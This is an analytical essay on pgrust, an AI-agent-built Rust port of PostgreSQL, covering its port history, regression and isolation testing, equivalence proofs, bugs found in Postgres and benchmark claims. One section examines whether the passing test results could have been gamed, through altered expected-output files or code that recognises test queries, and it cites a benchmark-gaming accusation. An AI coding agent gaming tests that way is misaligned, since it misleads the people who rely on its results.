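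Once Malis had stopped reading most of the agents' code, he let them work alone on features he expected them to do well and stepped in where he expected trouble. In his April post on malisper.me, he compares this to running Freshpaint, where he couldn't read all the code either and had to rely on guardrails. He accepted that a lot of "dumb code" would get in and thought it was faster to fix problems as they appeared.

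Programmers at a company usually read each other's code, and some of them remember why it looks the way it does. In pgrust other agents did most of the reviewing, so the comparison with a company is incomplete. The risk showed in pgrust-idiomatic, where agents audited the crates as they went but around ten thousand mismatches still accumulated where the crates met. The audits improved after this failure taught Malis what to tell the agents to look for.

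By August he was saying that one doesn't necessarily trust the AI's code, but does have to trust the testing infrastructure that the code must pass (Jamison, 2026, *pg_rust Co-Creator postgres.fm Interview*).

Much of this history could only have come from Malis and Seibel, such as what they told the agents, what they spent and when they gave up. Malis had little to gain from inventing three expensive failures. His explanations for the failures are less certain than the events, because he tried each method once and changed the models, tools and budget each time he changed the method. His account also can't include mistakes that nobody has noticed yet.

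Outsiders can check some of this account. The code of pgrust-og is in a public archive, the June code was public when Feng examined it, and anyone can run c2rust on Postgres in a few days. The failure of pgrust-idiomatic is harder to confirm, because Malis wrote in October that he and Seibel had done most of their development in private until then, and published code doesn't include the sessions in which agents succeeded or got stuck.

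### Rewrite or translation?

The June announcement on malisper.me calls pgrust a "Postgres rewrite". Feng rejects the word and calls the project "code laundering". He describes two attempts, a clean-room rewrite that failed after two months, followed by a translation of Postgres that succeeded in 13 days. He concludes that pgrust behaves like Postgres because it was translated from Postgres, and that the first attempt failed because it discarded thirty years of accumulated behaviour.

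Codex had Postgres's source code from the first day, so "clean-room" is the wrong term for pgrust-og. In a clean-room rewrite, programmers work from a description of what the original program does and never see its code, usually to avoid copying it. The April README described pgrust as "rewritten from scratch", which is fair for the architecture, but agents consulted the original in every attempt. The attempts differed in how closely they followed its structure. Malis never tried to build a compatible database without the source, so we can't learn from pgrust how that would have gone.

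The 13-day figure is also misleading because it leaves out the c2rust translation and all of pgrust-idiomatic, where Malis developed the skills and learned about the seams. The successful version cost about thirty times as much as pgrust-og, so method wasn't the only difference.

Even so, Malis draws much the same lesson as Feng. He thinks the root cause of pgrust-og's failure was working feature by feature, which let its internals diverge from those of Postgres. When the agents worked file by file, they kept the original structure.

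Whether the result counts as a translation depends partly on the part of the code. The c2rust output is a translation by any definition. In pgrust-fabled, the agents wrote new code with different types and different memory management, but they kept Postgres's division into files and functions and tried to preserve what each part did. Malis named his skill `port-crate`, and "port" is probably the most accurate word for the whole. Feng's description of a mechanical translation fits the parser best. Malis left it mostly as c2rust had produced it, because Postgres's own parser is generated by another program. A critic who searched the code in July counted 2,664 unsafe blocks and 1,835 unsafe functions, and Malis replied that most of them were in the parser.

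"Laundering" is a more serious charge, since it suggests that someone hid where the code came from. Feng found no PostgreSQL copyright notice at the top of any of the Rust files. The only attribution he found was in a README in the test data folder. Postgres's licence lets anyone modify and redistribute the code, but copies have to include the notice. Lawyers could argue about whether an AI port counts as a copy, but leaving the notice out of a port this close to the original is hard to defend, and adding it would be easy.

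The suggestion that Malis hid the code's origin is weaker. pgrust's name and README both refer to Postgres, and in July he described the use of c2rust in detail. But the June announcement doesn't mention c2rust, so early readers could easily have thought that agents had written the database from scratch.

Feng's better argument is that a port leaves behind some of the knowledge of how to keep Postgres reliable. He thinks this knowledge is stored in Postgres's tests, source code, history and people. Some checks in the source look redundant but exist because something once failed without them. A close port keeps many of these checks, even if nobody involved understands them, but the reasons for them are often in old mailing-list discussions or the memory of long-serving reviewers. This matters a great deal for pgrust because Malis wants to change Postgres's internals, and anyone who removes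 an odd-looking check needs to know why it was there.

Agents can recover some of the history by searching the public mailing lists and commit messages. Feng himself proposes having AI turn old discussions into new tests for Postgres. Malis doesn't mention doing anything like that in his account of the four attempts.

Whether pgrust is a port or a new program also affects how far it supports Luu's case for ambition. pgrust-fabled shows that two people with about $100,000 to spend on AI can port a million lines of C, given the complete source code and a large set of tests. Malis came closest to writing a new program with pgrust-og, which had its own architecture, but he gave up on it. The columnar storage and new query engine in later releases are better evidence for Luu's case, because Postgres had no equivalent for the agents to translate. Feng wrote before Malis released either.

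## What passing Postgres's regression tests shows

When Malis and Seibel published the June port, their main evidence that it worked was that it passed Postgres's regression tests. Postgres's developers wrote these tests for their own use, so passing them is stronger evidence than passing tests written by Malis's agents. How much stronger depends on what the tests cover and how Malis ran them.

### How the tests work

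The suite has about 230 test files of SQL. A script feeds each file to psql, Postgres's command-line client, saves everything psql prints and compares it with a stored file of expected output. Here is a made-up example of expected output, with each query followed by its result:

```
SELECT 7 / 2 AS quotient;
 quotient
----------
        3
(1 row)

SELECT 1 / 0;
ERROR:  division by zero
```

The first query has to return 3, because Postgres drops the remainder when it divides whole numbers. Some other databases return 3.5. The second query has to fail with exactly this message. Since the script compares text, a database that returned the right number under the wrong column heading would still fail the test.

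A database could pass this test and still get `-7 / 2` wrong. The real files average about 200 queries each, so they cover many more cases, but nobody can list every query users might send.

The isolation tests are a separate collection for transactions that overlap. Each test opens several sessions and runs their statements in a fixed order. Suppose an account holds 100 and two sessions add money to it:

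```
session 1:  add 10
session 2:  add 20      (has to wait for session 1)
session 1:  commit
session 2:  continues, then commits
balance:    130
```

If session 2 used the balance from before the wait, the account would end up with 120 and the first deposit would be lost. An isolation test catches this reliably because it always runs the statements in the same order. But it controls only the order of whole statements, so a bug that appears when two sessions access the same memory within a microsecond of each other could go undetected through thousands of runs.

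### What Malis reported

Malis announced on malisper.me in June that pgrust passed both the regression and isolation tests and could start from an existing Postgres 18.3 data directory. According to pgrust's README from late July, more than 46,000 regression queries match.

The tests don't check whether pgrust can start from an existing data directory, because the test script has pgrust create a new one. To use a directory that Postgres created, pgrust must read the table files and system catalogues in Postgres's format. Malis calls pgrust "disk compatible", but he doesn't say whether Postgres can open the directory again after pgrust has changed it, so it's safer to try this on a copy.

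How the agents used the tests also affects how much a pass shows. In the first version, which stalled at 96%, they worked from the failing tests. An agent working this way may fix the tested case and miss similar cases that the tests don't cover. In the June version, Malis writes on malisper.me, the agents ported the C code first and fixed the remaining bugs near the end. The tests were therefore closer to an independent check, so the 100% pass rate is better evidence than the four-point gain alone would suggest.

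These results don't necessarily apply to later versions. pgrust-og used threads, but the June port's README lists "multithreaded Postgres internals" as future work, so that port apparently went back to Postgres's model of one process per connection. The README also describes an unpublished successor that uses one thread per connection and passes all the regression tests. It doesn't mention isolation tests for that version, but the change from processes to threads is a good reason to run them again.

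### Feng's check of the test files

The easiest way to cheat on such a suite is to change the expected output. To check for this, Feng had Claude compare 18 of pgrust's test files with the originals from Postgres 18.3, byte for byte. The files included the expected output for joins, numeric calculations and parallel queries, as well as the lists of regression and isolation tests to run. Every file matched, and the regression list had all 230 entries. Feng concluded that the result appeared genuine.

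This makes widespread tampering unlikely, but it wouldn't necessarily catch a few changed files. If each test has one SQL file and one output file, there are about 460 files. If someone had altered ten of them, a random sample of 18 would miss all ten about two times in three. Anyone with both sets of files could find out by comparing them all, which takes one command.

Even with unaltered test files, pgrust could also contain code that recognises particular test queries. Milovidov later accused the project of something similar on ClickBench. Such code seems much less likely here, because writing it for thousands of varied queries would be harder than porting the functions they test. Feng explains how to run the suite but doesn't report a score of his own, so his article is more direct evidence that the files are unaltered than it is for the 100% score.

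### How pgrust's test run differs from Postgres's

Feng found that pgrust's public script runs the SQL files one at a time. Postgres's test program runs many of them in groups, with around twenty sessions active at once. The sessions mostly work on different tables, but they share the system catalogues, the memory that holds recently used data and the code that manages locks. If pgrust mishandled two sessions creating tables at the same moment, Postgres's test program might expose the bug, but running the files one at a time could not.

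The script also starts the server with `-F`, which turns off fsync, the call that makes a program wait until its data has moved from the operating system's memory to the disk. Postgres normally waits for its write-ahead log, a record of changes, to reach the disk before it tells a client that a transaction has committed. After a crash, it replays the log to restore any changes missing from the tables.

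Feng considers it normal to turn off fsync for regression testing. The output is the same either way, since no test cuts the power. So even if pgrust passes every test, we learn almost nothing about whether it keeps committed data safe.

The late July README also includes `-F` in its ordinary command for starting pgrust. A database started that way may lose or corrupt committed data in a power cut. If only the pgrust process crashes, data it has already passed to the operating system can still reach the disk, so killing the process and finding the data intact doesn't show that it would survive a power cut.

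Feng found no continuous integration (a service that runs the tests automatically after each change) in the public repository. A pass in June therefore doesn't show that the next day's code also passed. Malis had automated tests on GitHub for pgrust-og. He may also have run tests privately on later versions, but there was no public record of the results.

The isolation tests were harder to repeat because the default test command didn't include them and running them required a separate copy of the Postgres source code. Casual users are therefore less likely to have confirmed the result, though the inconvenience isn't suspicious.

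It isn't clear how many of these limits still hold. In late July, the README still included `-F` in the start command and gave instructions for running only the regression tests. When Malis announced the October beta, he didn't mention fsync, continuous integration or the isolation tests, or give a new regression score. Public automated tests would show whether the current code still passes.

Postgres's suite also has no tests for some of the new features. The October beta added transactions to pgrust's columnar tables, which store each column's values together. Postgres has no such tables. Malis could check many query results by rerunning the existing SQL tests with columnar tables in place of ordinary ones, but he would still need new tests for how the format recovers from a crash.

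### Failures that Postgres's own tests missed

Postgres passes its own regression tests before every release and still has bugs. Some of its worst bugs have involved conditions that an ordinary test run doesn't create.

**Disk errors.** In 2018, Postgres's developers learned that they had misunderstood what Linux does when fsync fails. Feng says the misunderstanding had lasted twenty years. It could lose data like this:

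1. Postgres hands a changed page of a table to the operating system, which keeps it in memory.
2. The system tries to write the page to disk, and the disk reports an error.
3. Postgres calls fsync and gets the error, so it tries again later.
4. The system has meanwhile marked the page as no longer needing to be written, so the second fsync succeeds.
5. Postgres concludes that the page is safe and discards the part of the log that could have restored it.

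Postgres now deliberately crashes after such an error by default and recovers from the log. No regression test run on a healthy disk catches the original mistake. At a meeting with Linux developers that year, someone asked whether Postgres had tests that reproduced the problem. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, the Postgres developer Andres Freund said the project had some but they needed to improve, and that a framework for simulating disk failures was in development.

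A faithful port of version 18.3 should include the deliberate crash. But if an agent had left it out, pgrust would still pass every regression test, because that code runs only when a disk fails.

When several transactions lock the same row, Postgres stores a single number in the row to represent the group, which it calls a multixact. Version 9.3, released in 2013, used multixacts more, and Postgres had to keep some of them after their transactions finished and clean them up later. Mistakes in this code corrupted data, and Feng says they took more than a year of minor releases to resolve.

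Multixact numbers can run out and start again, much like the transaction numbers that vacuum has to manage. Test runs are far too short to reach that point. If each of the 46,000 regression queries used one transaction number, the run would use about 0.002% of the usable range.

Multixacts still cause bugs in Postgres. The PostgreSQL Global Development Group's notes for 18.3, the version that pgrust copies, describe a fix for a bug that could make a server fail while replaying a log from an older minor release. The bug was in code meant to account for how earlier versions handled multixact wraparound. A test that starts with a new, empty database has no old log to replay, so it can't trigger this bug.

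Serializable is Postgres's strictest isolation level. Transactions that run at the same time must have the same effect as if they had run one after another in some order. Suppose a forum must always have at least one moderator and currently has two. Both try to resign at the same time, each in a transaction that first checks that the other is still a moderator. If both checks happen before either resignation, both checks pass and the forum ends up with no moderators. If the transactions had run one after another, the second check would have failed, so a serializable database must stop one of the transactions.

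Postgres's isolation tests already included simple cases of this kind, but in 2020 Jepsen, a firm that tests databases, found a violation in Postgres 12.3. Feng says the developers fixed it within weeks. Jepsen usually has many clients run randomly generated transactions, then searches the results for contradictions. This can produce combinations that nobody thought to write a test for.

More recently, in August, the PostgreSQL wiki's *PostgreSQL 19 Open Items* listed an old timing bug in the code that turns the log into a stream of changes for other programs, and a crash while planning one type of nested query. Malis's testing found more bugs in Postgres, and Luu lists several of them.

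### How much a full pass is worth

A full pass is strong evidence that pgrust gives the same answers as Postgres on the features the suite covers, at least with one client and no faults. That is a demanding standard for a new database. *ParticleDB 1.1.4* (Kingsbury, 2026) reports on Jepsen's tests of another Rust database, which the software company Orkes wrote from scratch and paid Jepsen to test. Kingsbury found 96 issues, including strings that turned into integers and dropped tables that came back distorted. Most could occur with just one server, one client and no faults. A database that matches Postgres on 46,000 queries is unlikely to have many bugs that obvious.

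In the last version Kingsbury tested, Orkes appeared to have fixed all but ten of the issues, but ParticleDB could still lose committed writes in normal operation. Orkes says a later version fixes the rest. ParticleDB's bugs show that a database can still lose data after dozens of fixes, but we can't use them to estimate how many bugs pgrust has, because ParticleDB isn't a port of Postgres.

Postgres's developers chose many of the tests because of mistakes that earlier programmers had made in the C code. An agent porting that code to Rust may make different mistakes, such as the confusion over table references in pgrust-idiomatic. A new database also has no history of use to expose the mistakes that the tests miss.

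Postgres's source code also includes tests outside the regression and isolation suites. Some start several servers, stop one abruptly, and check recovery and replication (keeping a live copy on another machine). Malis's June announcement doesn't mention these tests, though he had given up on pgrust-og partly because he feared hidden differences in replication and backups. The notes to his Postgres FM podcast interview link to the 2018 fsync discussion and to Antithesis, a company that tests software under simulated faults. Testing for such failures probably came up in the interview, but the links don't show that anyone has tested pgrust this way.

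Feng points out that a failure in pgrust could also be useful to Postgres. If pgrust breaks under a real workload that Postgres handles correctly, someone has found a rule that the suite doesn't cover. Postgres's developers can't simply copy pgrust's AGPL code, but they can write a test for that rule.

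## Proofs, differential testing and the bugs found in Postgres

After the regression suite, Malis began comparing pgrust with Postgres one function at a time. In August 2026 he said that after two weeks he had proofs that over 1,000 user-facing functions have exactly the same logic in both databases. For functions whose equivalence was hard to prove, he had run millions of inputs through the C and Rust versions and got the same results every time. He estimated that he had covered about 15% of what needed checking. He had also found about 100 bugs in pgrust and about 20 in Postgres.

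Luu's case for trusting pgrust relies mostly on the 20 bugs in Postgres, but the other figures are more informative about pgrust itself.

### Proving that two functions agree

A proof of equivalence covers every input within stated limits, while an ordinary test runs a function only on particular inputs. The notes to Malis's Postgres FM interview link to Kani, an open-source tool for proving properties of Rust code, so he probably used it for at least some of the proofs.

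Postgres's `money` type stores an amount as a whole number of cents. To check that the C and Rust versions divide such amounts in the same way, a programmer could write something like this (the two division functions are made up):

```rust
#[kani::proof]
fn same_division() {
    let amount: i64 = kani::any();
    let divisor: i64 = kani::any();
    kani::assume(divisor != 0);
    assert!(postgres_div(amount, divisor) == pgrust_div(amount, divisor));
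}
```

Here `kani::any()` stands for any 64-bit whole number. Kani turns both functions and the comparison into one large logical formula, which has a solution only if some pair of inputs makes the assertion fail, and passes it to a solver. If the solver finds a solution, the programmer gets a pair that makes the assertion fail. If the solver shows that there is no solution, Kani has proved the assertion for all 2^128 pairs without running the functions on any of them.

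The `kani::assume` line excludes division by zero, which Postgres handles separately. Assumptions like this are easy to get wrong. If the programmer had also excluded -1, Kani would have reported success and missed a real bug in Postgres.

Loops are harder because Kani is a bounded model checker, which writes out the body of a loop a fixed number of times. If the loop could run more times than that, Kani reports a failure, and the programmer usually responds by restricting the inputs, for example to strings of at most eight bytes. The proof then covers every string up to that length, but not longer strings.

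Some bugs appear only with large inputs. PostgreSQL's *Release 18.6* (2026) describes one in `ltree`, an extension for storing paths through a tree. Comparisons could go wrong once a value had more than about 14,653 labels, so a proof for values of up to ten labels would have missed it. Malis's figure of 1,000 functions doesn't separate bounded proofs from complete ones. Functions that take text, arrays or JSON usually contain loops, so many of the proofs are probably bounded.

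Kani also reads only Rust. To use it on both versions, Malis needed a Rust translation of each C function. The c2rust translation would do, but the proof would then depend on c2rust having translated the function correctly. He left this detail out of his August summary. He did say he had engaged a company called Aretta for "more serious formal verification", so he apparently regarded his own proofs as a start.

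### Giving both versions the same inputs

When a proof is impractical, a programmer can use differential fuzzing. It usually works like this:

1. A program called a fuzzer generates an input, often by changing a few bytes of an earlier one.
2. It gives the input to both the C function and the Rust function.
3. It compares the results, including any error messages.
4. If they differ, it looks for the smallest input that still produces a difference.
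5. A person or an agent works out which version is wrong.

Millions of matching results don't rule out bugs that a busy database could hit often. If 3 million random inputs produce no difference, we can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in a million such inputs would. But a busy database might call a common function 1,000 times a second, so even a one-in-a-million difference could occur about every 17 minutes. The estimate also applies only if real inputs resemble the generated ones.

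Fuzzers do much better when they favour awkward values. Only one pair of numbers out of 2^128 triggers the money bug described below, so a fuzzer using purely random inputs would almost never find it. A fuzzer that picks both numbers from a list of 20 awkward values, including -1 and the smallest possible amount, would find it about once in 400 tries.

### The quadtree bug

Malis's favourite of the Postgres bugs is *BUG #19597* (Malis, 2026), which is in an index for points on a plane. The index is a quadtree, which divides the plane into four quadrants around a centre. When a quadrant gets too full, the index divides it in the same way.

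Postgres chooses a quadrant for a new point by checking whether the point is above, below or level with the centre, and then whether it is to the left, to the right or in line with it. The function has one test for each quadrant and raises an error, "impossible case", if a point passes none of them.

Postgres treats two coordinates as equal if they are within a millionth of each other. For a point at height p and a centre at height c, the three vertical comparisons are:

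```
level:   |p - c| <= 0.000001
above:   p > c + 0.000001
below:   p + 0.000001 < c
```

In exact arithmetic, one of these is always true. But Postgres stores coordinates as doubles, a 64-bit format that can represent only some numbers, and the gaps between those numbers widen as the numbers get larger. Neighbouring doubles are about 0.0000019 apart just below 2^34 (17,179,869,184) and about 0.0000038 apart just above it. The computer rounds the result of every addition to the nearest double.

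Malis put the centre on the last double before 2^34 and the new point on 2^34 itself:

```
c = 17179869183.999998
p = 17179869184

level?   p - c is about 0.0000019, which is more than 0.000001     no
above?   c + 0.000001 rounds up to 17179869184, which equals p     no
below?   p + 0.000001 rounds back to 17179869184, more than c      no
```

The point is above the centre by almost twice the tolerance. But c plus the tolerance is just over halfway to the next double, so it rounds up to that double. All three comparisons are then false, and no quadrant fits, whatever the point's horizontal position.

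Users can't set the centre directly, because Postgres uses the average of the points it is dividing. Malis therefore inserted 4,000 identical points, built the index and then tried to add points at 2^34. Postgres rejected them with the "impossible case" error, but the server kept running.

The comparisons fail whenever c plus the tolerance rounds up to exactly p, so the bug doesn't require the change in spacing at 2^34 that he uses to explain it. It occurs for any two neighbouring doubles between 2^33 and 2^34, and can also occur for coordinates between 0.5 and 1. In the smaller range, however, the distance between the points has to match a particular value to about one part in nine billion, so real data would hardly ever trigger the bug.

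Another contributor, Ayush Tiwari, reproduced the bug within three hours. He wrote a patch that falls back on exact comparisons when none of the usual tests match. Andrey Rachitskiy (2026) replied with a revised version and a regression test. On August 18, Pierre Forstmann (2026) reviewed and approved the patch.

### Four other bugs, and how the developers replied

**Money.** In *BUG #19586* (Malis, 2026), Malis divides the most negative possible amount of money by -1. A 64-bit integer can hold numbers from -2^63 to 2^63 - 1, so the correct answer is too large by one. On Intel and AMD processors, Postgres gave a misleading error about floating-point numbers. On ARM processors, it returned the original amount, -$92,233,720,368,547,758.08, without an error.

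Postgres's developers had known about this type's overflow problems since at least 2017, when a mailing-list thread was titled *money type's overflow handling is woefully incomplete*. A change in 2024 added checks to multiplication but not to division. Rachitskiy wrote a fix, and David Rowley (2026) announced on August 4 that he had added it to Postgres. According to the commit message, *Fix missing money overflow checks for INT64_MIN / -1*, the division could at worst have caused a crash.

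*BUG #19594* (Malis, 2026) shows that Postgres can accept a JSONPath query it should reject. JSONPath, a query language for JSON, requires strict rules when Postgres reads a time using a pattern, such as `HH24MI` for hours followed by minutes. Postgres parses each pattern once and caches the result in one of 20 slots, each labeled strict or lenient, but it didn't update the label when it reused a slot. In Malis's demonstration, Postgres first rejects a query whose pattern has a "z" between the hours and the minutes, which the strict rules don't allow. After he uses 21 other patterns or modes to fill the cache and make Postgres reuse a slot, the same query in the same session returns 12:34:00.

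Rachitskiy traced the mistake to a 2019 change and attached a patch. Malis expected to find many more bugs and had asked whether he should submit them in a way that was easier for the developers. Rachitskiy answered, "The more you find, the more we fix."

**Password hashing.** The `crypt()` function in the pgcrypto extension combines a password with a salt, a short string that gives identical passwords different hashes. Its oldest hashing method copies the first two bytes of the salt into the result. A euro sign takes up three bytes, so a salt that starts with one leaves an incomplete character in the result. *BUG #19600* (Malis, 2026) shows that Postgres stores this text without an error but later fails to convert it to upper case or load it back from an exported file. Salts from pgcrypto's own generator can't cause the problem. Rachitskiy thanked Malis for the "steady flow of bug reports"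 and attached a patch that checks the result.

**Dictionaries.** *BUG #19595* (Malis, 2026) covers three memory errors in the code that loads spelling dictionaries for text search. One is a write past the end of a list. To trigger any of them, someone would have to put a malformed dictionary file on the server. Malis first reported them privately as a security problem, but Tom Lane, a senior Postgres developer, asked him to repost them publicly because Postgres treats dictionary files as trusted.

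Lane added a fix the same day. In *Fix memory-safety bugs in the ispell/hunspell dictionary loader* (Lane, 2026), he wrote that real dictionary files were unlikely to trigger the errors, "but they're certainly bugs". He left out the proposed tests, partly because he didn't want Postgres to ship broken files as sample data. A port could therefore contain the same errors and still pass the regression suite.

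The August 13 release included the money and dictionary fixes. Its notes list no fix for the other three bugs.

### How checking a copy can expose faults in the original

Some of these bugs occur where C and Rust behave differently. C doesn't define what happens when a program divides the smallest integer by -1, so the result depends on the processor. In Rust, ordinary division stops with an error in this case on every machine. A line-by-line port of the money function would disagree with Postgres on ARM, and investigating the difference would reveal the bug. Safe Rust also prevents writing past the end of a list, and its standard text type accepts only complete characters. These rules could have exposed the dictionary and pgcrypto bugs in a similar way.

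This is partly a guess, because Malis doesn't say in his reports how he found each bug. One clue is that a test file from the dictionary report contains "nlag" where Postgres expects "flag", which looks like a fuzzer's one-letter change. Another is Malis's offer, in the same report, to send more "minimized" files.

Kani could have helped with the quadtree even if both versions contained the same mistake. Besides checking the programmer's assertions, it checks whether Rust code can stop with an unexpected error. If the port stopped with such an error in the "impossible case", Kani could show that a point can trigger it.

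But many faults shared by both databases would go unnoticed. If agents had copied the pattern cache exactly, including the missing update, both databases would have given the same wrong answer and the comparison would have passed. After Malis's dictionary report, Ewan Young described a ten-year-old fault in the same thread. If one setting came too late in a dictionary file, Postgres silently stopped splitting compound words, so a search for "ball" would miss a document containing "footballklubber". A port with the same logic would miss that document too, and a correct proof of equivalence would confirm that the two databases agree.

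When the versions disagree, someone has to decide which is right. By Malis's count, pgrust was wrong about five times as often as Postgres. When he reports a Postgres bug, he usually supports his claim by showing that Postgres handles a similar case differently. For example, Postgres gives an out-of-range error for the same division on ordinary integers, and it rejects the bytes from `crypt()` when a user enters them directly. He also has to decide whether pgrust should copy each Postgres bug. Fixing a bug before Postgres does makes pgrust more correct but less compatible.

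Equivalence also applies to only one version of Postgres, 18.3, and its developers have fixed many bugs since then. PostgreSQL's *Release 18.7* (2026), from November, warns of several bugs that could corrupt indexes and tells users not to trust their existing incremental backups. Malis and Seibel have to check whether such bugs also affect pgrust. If a later release corrects the logic of a function they proved equivalent to the 18.3 version, pgrust almost certainly needs the same correction.

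### Do the bugs show that Malis tested thoroughly?

Luu infers from the Postgres bugs that "there's a substantial amount of testing happening". The bug reports support that, since they include short programs that reproduce each fault, and Malis filed several in a few days. But finding bugs in Postgres became much easier in 2026, and people did it without rewriting the database.

Robert Haas, one of the developers with permission to change the official code, gives figures in *Postgres 19 is late, and it's AI's fault* (Haas, 2026), which Haas first published on October 21. He counted commits between April 8, when Postgres stops accepting new features for the year's release, and September 25:

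| Where the commits went | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main development branch | 1,037 | 1,443 |
| Upcoming release | 724 | 1,169 |
| Previous year's release | 248 | 433 |

Most of the commits in the lower rows are also in the main branch, because developers copy fixes from there to the releases. The number that went only into the main branch fell slightly, so the increase came from fixes also copied to a release. Haas attributes the increase to the huge number of people who now report bugs they found with AI models. The models can draft fixes too, but people still have to review them.

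Haas counts commits rather than bugs, and his figures don't separate bugs that AI found from others. He considers whether Postgres's developers made more mistakes this year, but doubts that anyone on the project thinks this is the main cause. The 75% rise in fixes to the previous year's release supports him, since it includes fixes for code already in use.

Peter Eisentraut, another Postgres developer, is more cautious about blaming AI. In *The reverts will continue until morale improves* (Eisentraut, 2026), he says the developers removed about 8 to 10 significant features from Postgres 19 after testing began, when removing one is normal. Some had serious design faults, and he thinks coincidence may have played a part. But others had many small bugs that people would once have found over five years. With AI-assisted review, he writes, a developer may get 40 reports at once and run out of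 time, even if each bug needs only a three-line fix.

Both men also say that security fixes took time that developers would normally have spent reviewing the release. Postgres 19 came out on November 19, about a month after the latest usual release date. The developers also used AI in their reviews. In *scary patch contest*, Haas had Claude rank the riskiest new features, then asked his colleagues whether to remove any.

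AI tools were finding bugs in Postgres before pgrust existed. One, Xint Code, found two buffer overflows for a contest in December 2025, according to *twenty years three cves one ai*. Lane (2026), in *Potential buffer overrun in spell.c's CheckAffix()*, reported that by April the tool had found another in the dictionary code where Malis later found three errors. Conventional tools could find some of these bugs too. Lakhin, in *BUG #18835*, had already reached the quadtree's "impossible case" with SQLsmith, a random query generator. He used a different input, the special value "not a number", which Tiwari deliberately left as an error in the patch.

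The 20 bugs found in Postgres show that somebody tested it carefully, but someone with an AI model could have filed similar reports without rewriting Postgres. The 100 bugs in pgrust are better evidence that Malis tested his own database, but they are harder to interpret, because so many bugs could mean thorough testing, poor code or both.

The August release also provides a rough check on how thorough Malis was. It fixed a buffer overrun in `to_char()`, one of the functions that use the faulty pattern cache. People had reported ways to use the overrun to run their own code on a server. PostgreSQL credits eleven people with reporting it, but not Malis. He may have found it too late to be credited, or he may not have tested that part of the function. Safe Rust would also have prevented the overrun in pgrust. Still, finding one bug in a function is weak evidence that it has no others.

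### The other 85%

If the rest of pgrust has bugs at the same rate as the 15% of the surface where 100 were found, there would be about 670 in total, with about 570 still to find. The same calculation for Postgres gives about 130, with 110 still to find. Neither estimate is very reliable.

Estimates of the total number of bugs in Postgres based on Malis's progress are unstable. On August 1 he wrote that he had found nine bugs and was maybe 10% of the way through the code, which implies a total of 90. By the time he reached 15% he had found about 20, which implies about 130.

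It also isn't clear what the 15% measures. Postgres has a little over 3,000 built-in functions by Malis's count, so proofs for 1,000 of them would cover about a third. He must have been counting other parts of the database as well.

The parts he covered early were probably not typical. A function that takes two numbers and returns a third is much easier to prove correct than code that recovers a table after a crash. Kani also doesn't check how threads interact, and pgrust's use of threads is one of its biggest differences from Postgres. Bugs in that code could be rarer than in the built-in functions and still do much more damage, for example by losing a confirmed order rather than returning the wrong error message. For these parts Malis turned to Antithesis, which he said in August would test pgrust under simulated faults.

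There are other reasons to lower the estimate. Agents tend to repeat their mistakes, so after finding one bug Malis could have had them search the rest of the code for the same pattern. Version 0.3 was also mostly bug fixes and compatibility work, so it probably fixed many of the bugs pgrust had in August.

Version 0.4 then added a new query engine. To find bugs in it, Malis can still run the same SQL on pgrust and Postgres and compare the answers. But much of the new engine has no counterpart in Postgres's C code, so he can't check those parts by proving each function equivalent to the original.

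## How fast pgrust is, and why

The June port was about eight times slower than Postgres. By early August Malis said pgrust was 300 times faster on analytical queries, and in October he announced that it was up to three times as fast as ClickHouse, a database built specifically for analytical queries on tables with trillions of rows (Schulze, Schreiber and colleagues, 2024, *ClickHouse*).

### The claims, version by version

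| Version | Transactions, against Postgres | ClickBench, against Postgres | ClickBench, against ClickHouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| July development version | 50% faster | About 300 times faster | Half as fast |
| 0.2, late July | 30% faster | 300 times faster | 18.5% faster |
| 0.4-beta, October | No new figure | No new figure | "As much as 3×" faster |

ClickBench runs its 43 queries on a single table of about 100 million page views. As ClickHouse points out, it involves no joins. Each query runs three times, first "cold", with the data still on disk, and then twice "hot".

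The figures in the table don't quite agree. If pgrust was 300 times faster than Postgres in July and half as fast as ClickHouse, then ClickHouse was 600 times faster than Postgres. The figures for version 0.2 imply that ClickHouse was only about 250 times faster. Neither of the older databases changed that much in a few weeks, so Malis probably used different machines or different ClickBench scores, or rounded generously. Feng estimates that ClickHouse is 100 to 1,000 times faster than Postgres, a range that includes both figures.

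An 18.5% lead is also small for this benchmark. In *Lies, Damn Lies and Database Benchmarks*, Pechkurov (2026) made reasonable changes to ClickBench, one at a time, and found that they reshuffled the ranking of hot runs. He works on QuestDB, another competitor, but his finding applies to every entry. The October figure is larger, but "as much as" describes the best case, and a typical query may gain much less.

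When Malis first gave the July figures, nobody else could check them because, as Feng noted, the code, settings and hardware were all private. The most important of these, the code, became public with the release of version 0.2 a few weeks later.

### Transactions and durability

Most applications that use Postgres run transactions, so the 30% speedup matters more to them than the 300-fold one. In July Malis tested pgrust with sysbench-tpcc, which is modelled on the TPC-C benchmark. It simulates clients of a wholesale company entering orders, recording payments and checking stock. He credited the gain to batching, prefetching (loading data before the processor needs it) and smaller changes.

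Malis hasn't explained why the figure fell from 50% to 30%. The August post on malisper.me refers only to "OLTP benchmarks" (transactional ones), so the later figure may cover several tests. The 30% figure fits another claim in the same post, that version 0.2 was ten times faster than the previous version. If the previous version was the June port, which ran at an eighth of Postgres's speed, version 0.2 would be about 25% faster than Postgres.

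The August post doesn't give the machine or settings used for the transactional tests, and the settings matter a lot. If transactions spend half their time waiting for the disk, turning off fsync doubles the speed. There is no evidence that Malis turned it off only for pgrust, but the start command in pgrust's README did turn it off at the time. The fsync setting doesn't affect the analytical results, because those queries only read data.

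### Threads instead of processes

The operating system gives each process its own memory, so one process can't use an address from another. Postgres processes that work on the same query have to copy data into a region they share, or build it there from the start. pgrust uses threads, which share memory and can pass each other the data's address.

Malis's example is a hash join. To match orders with customers, a database can put the customers into a hash table, a structure for fast lookups, and then look up each order's customer. In July Malis said that Postgres's parallel workers each build their own hash table, then copy the rows to a leader, which builds another. A critic correctly replied that Postgres can keep hash tables in shared memory. Since version 11, from 2018, workers have been able to build one shared table for a join. Malis's description fits grouping better, where each worker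 produces partial counts and the leader combines them.

The same critic said that threads and processes perform about equally well, and that Postgres's developers want threads because they make development easier. I think this is closer to Malis's position than it sounds. Both agree that code for shared memory is a lot of work to write, and people write fewer clever parallel algorithms when each one is a lot of work. Malis has since written a scheduler that assigns idle processor cores to queries already in progress. But ClickBench can't show how much threads contribute, because pgrust changed so many other things at once, and ClickBench's queries don't include the joins Malis uses as his example.

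Separate processes give Postgres only limited isolation. If one dies unexpectedly, it may have damaged the shared memory, so Postgres disconnects everyone and recovers from its log. It can recover by itself because its supervising process survives. If pgrust's only process crashes, something outside pgrust has to restart it.

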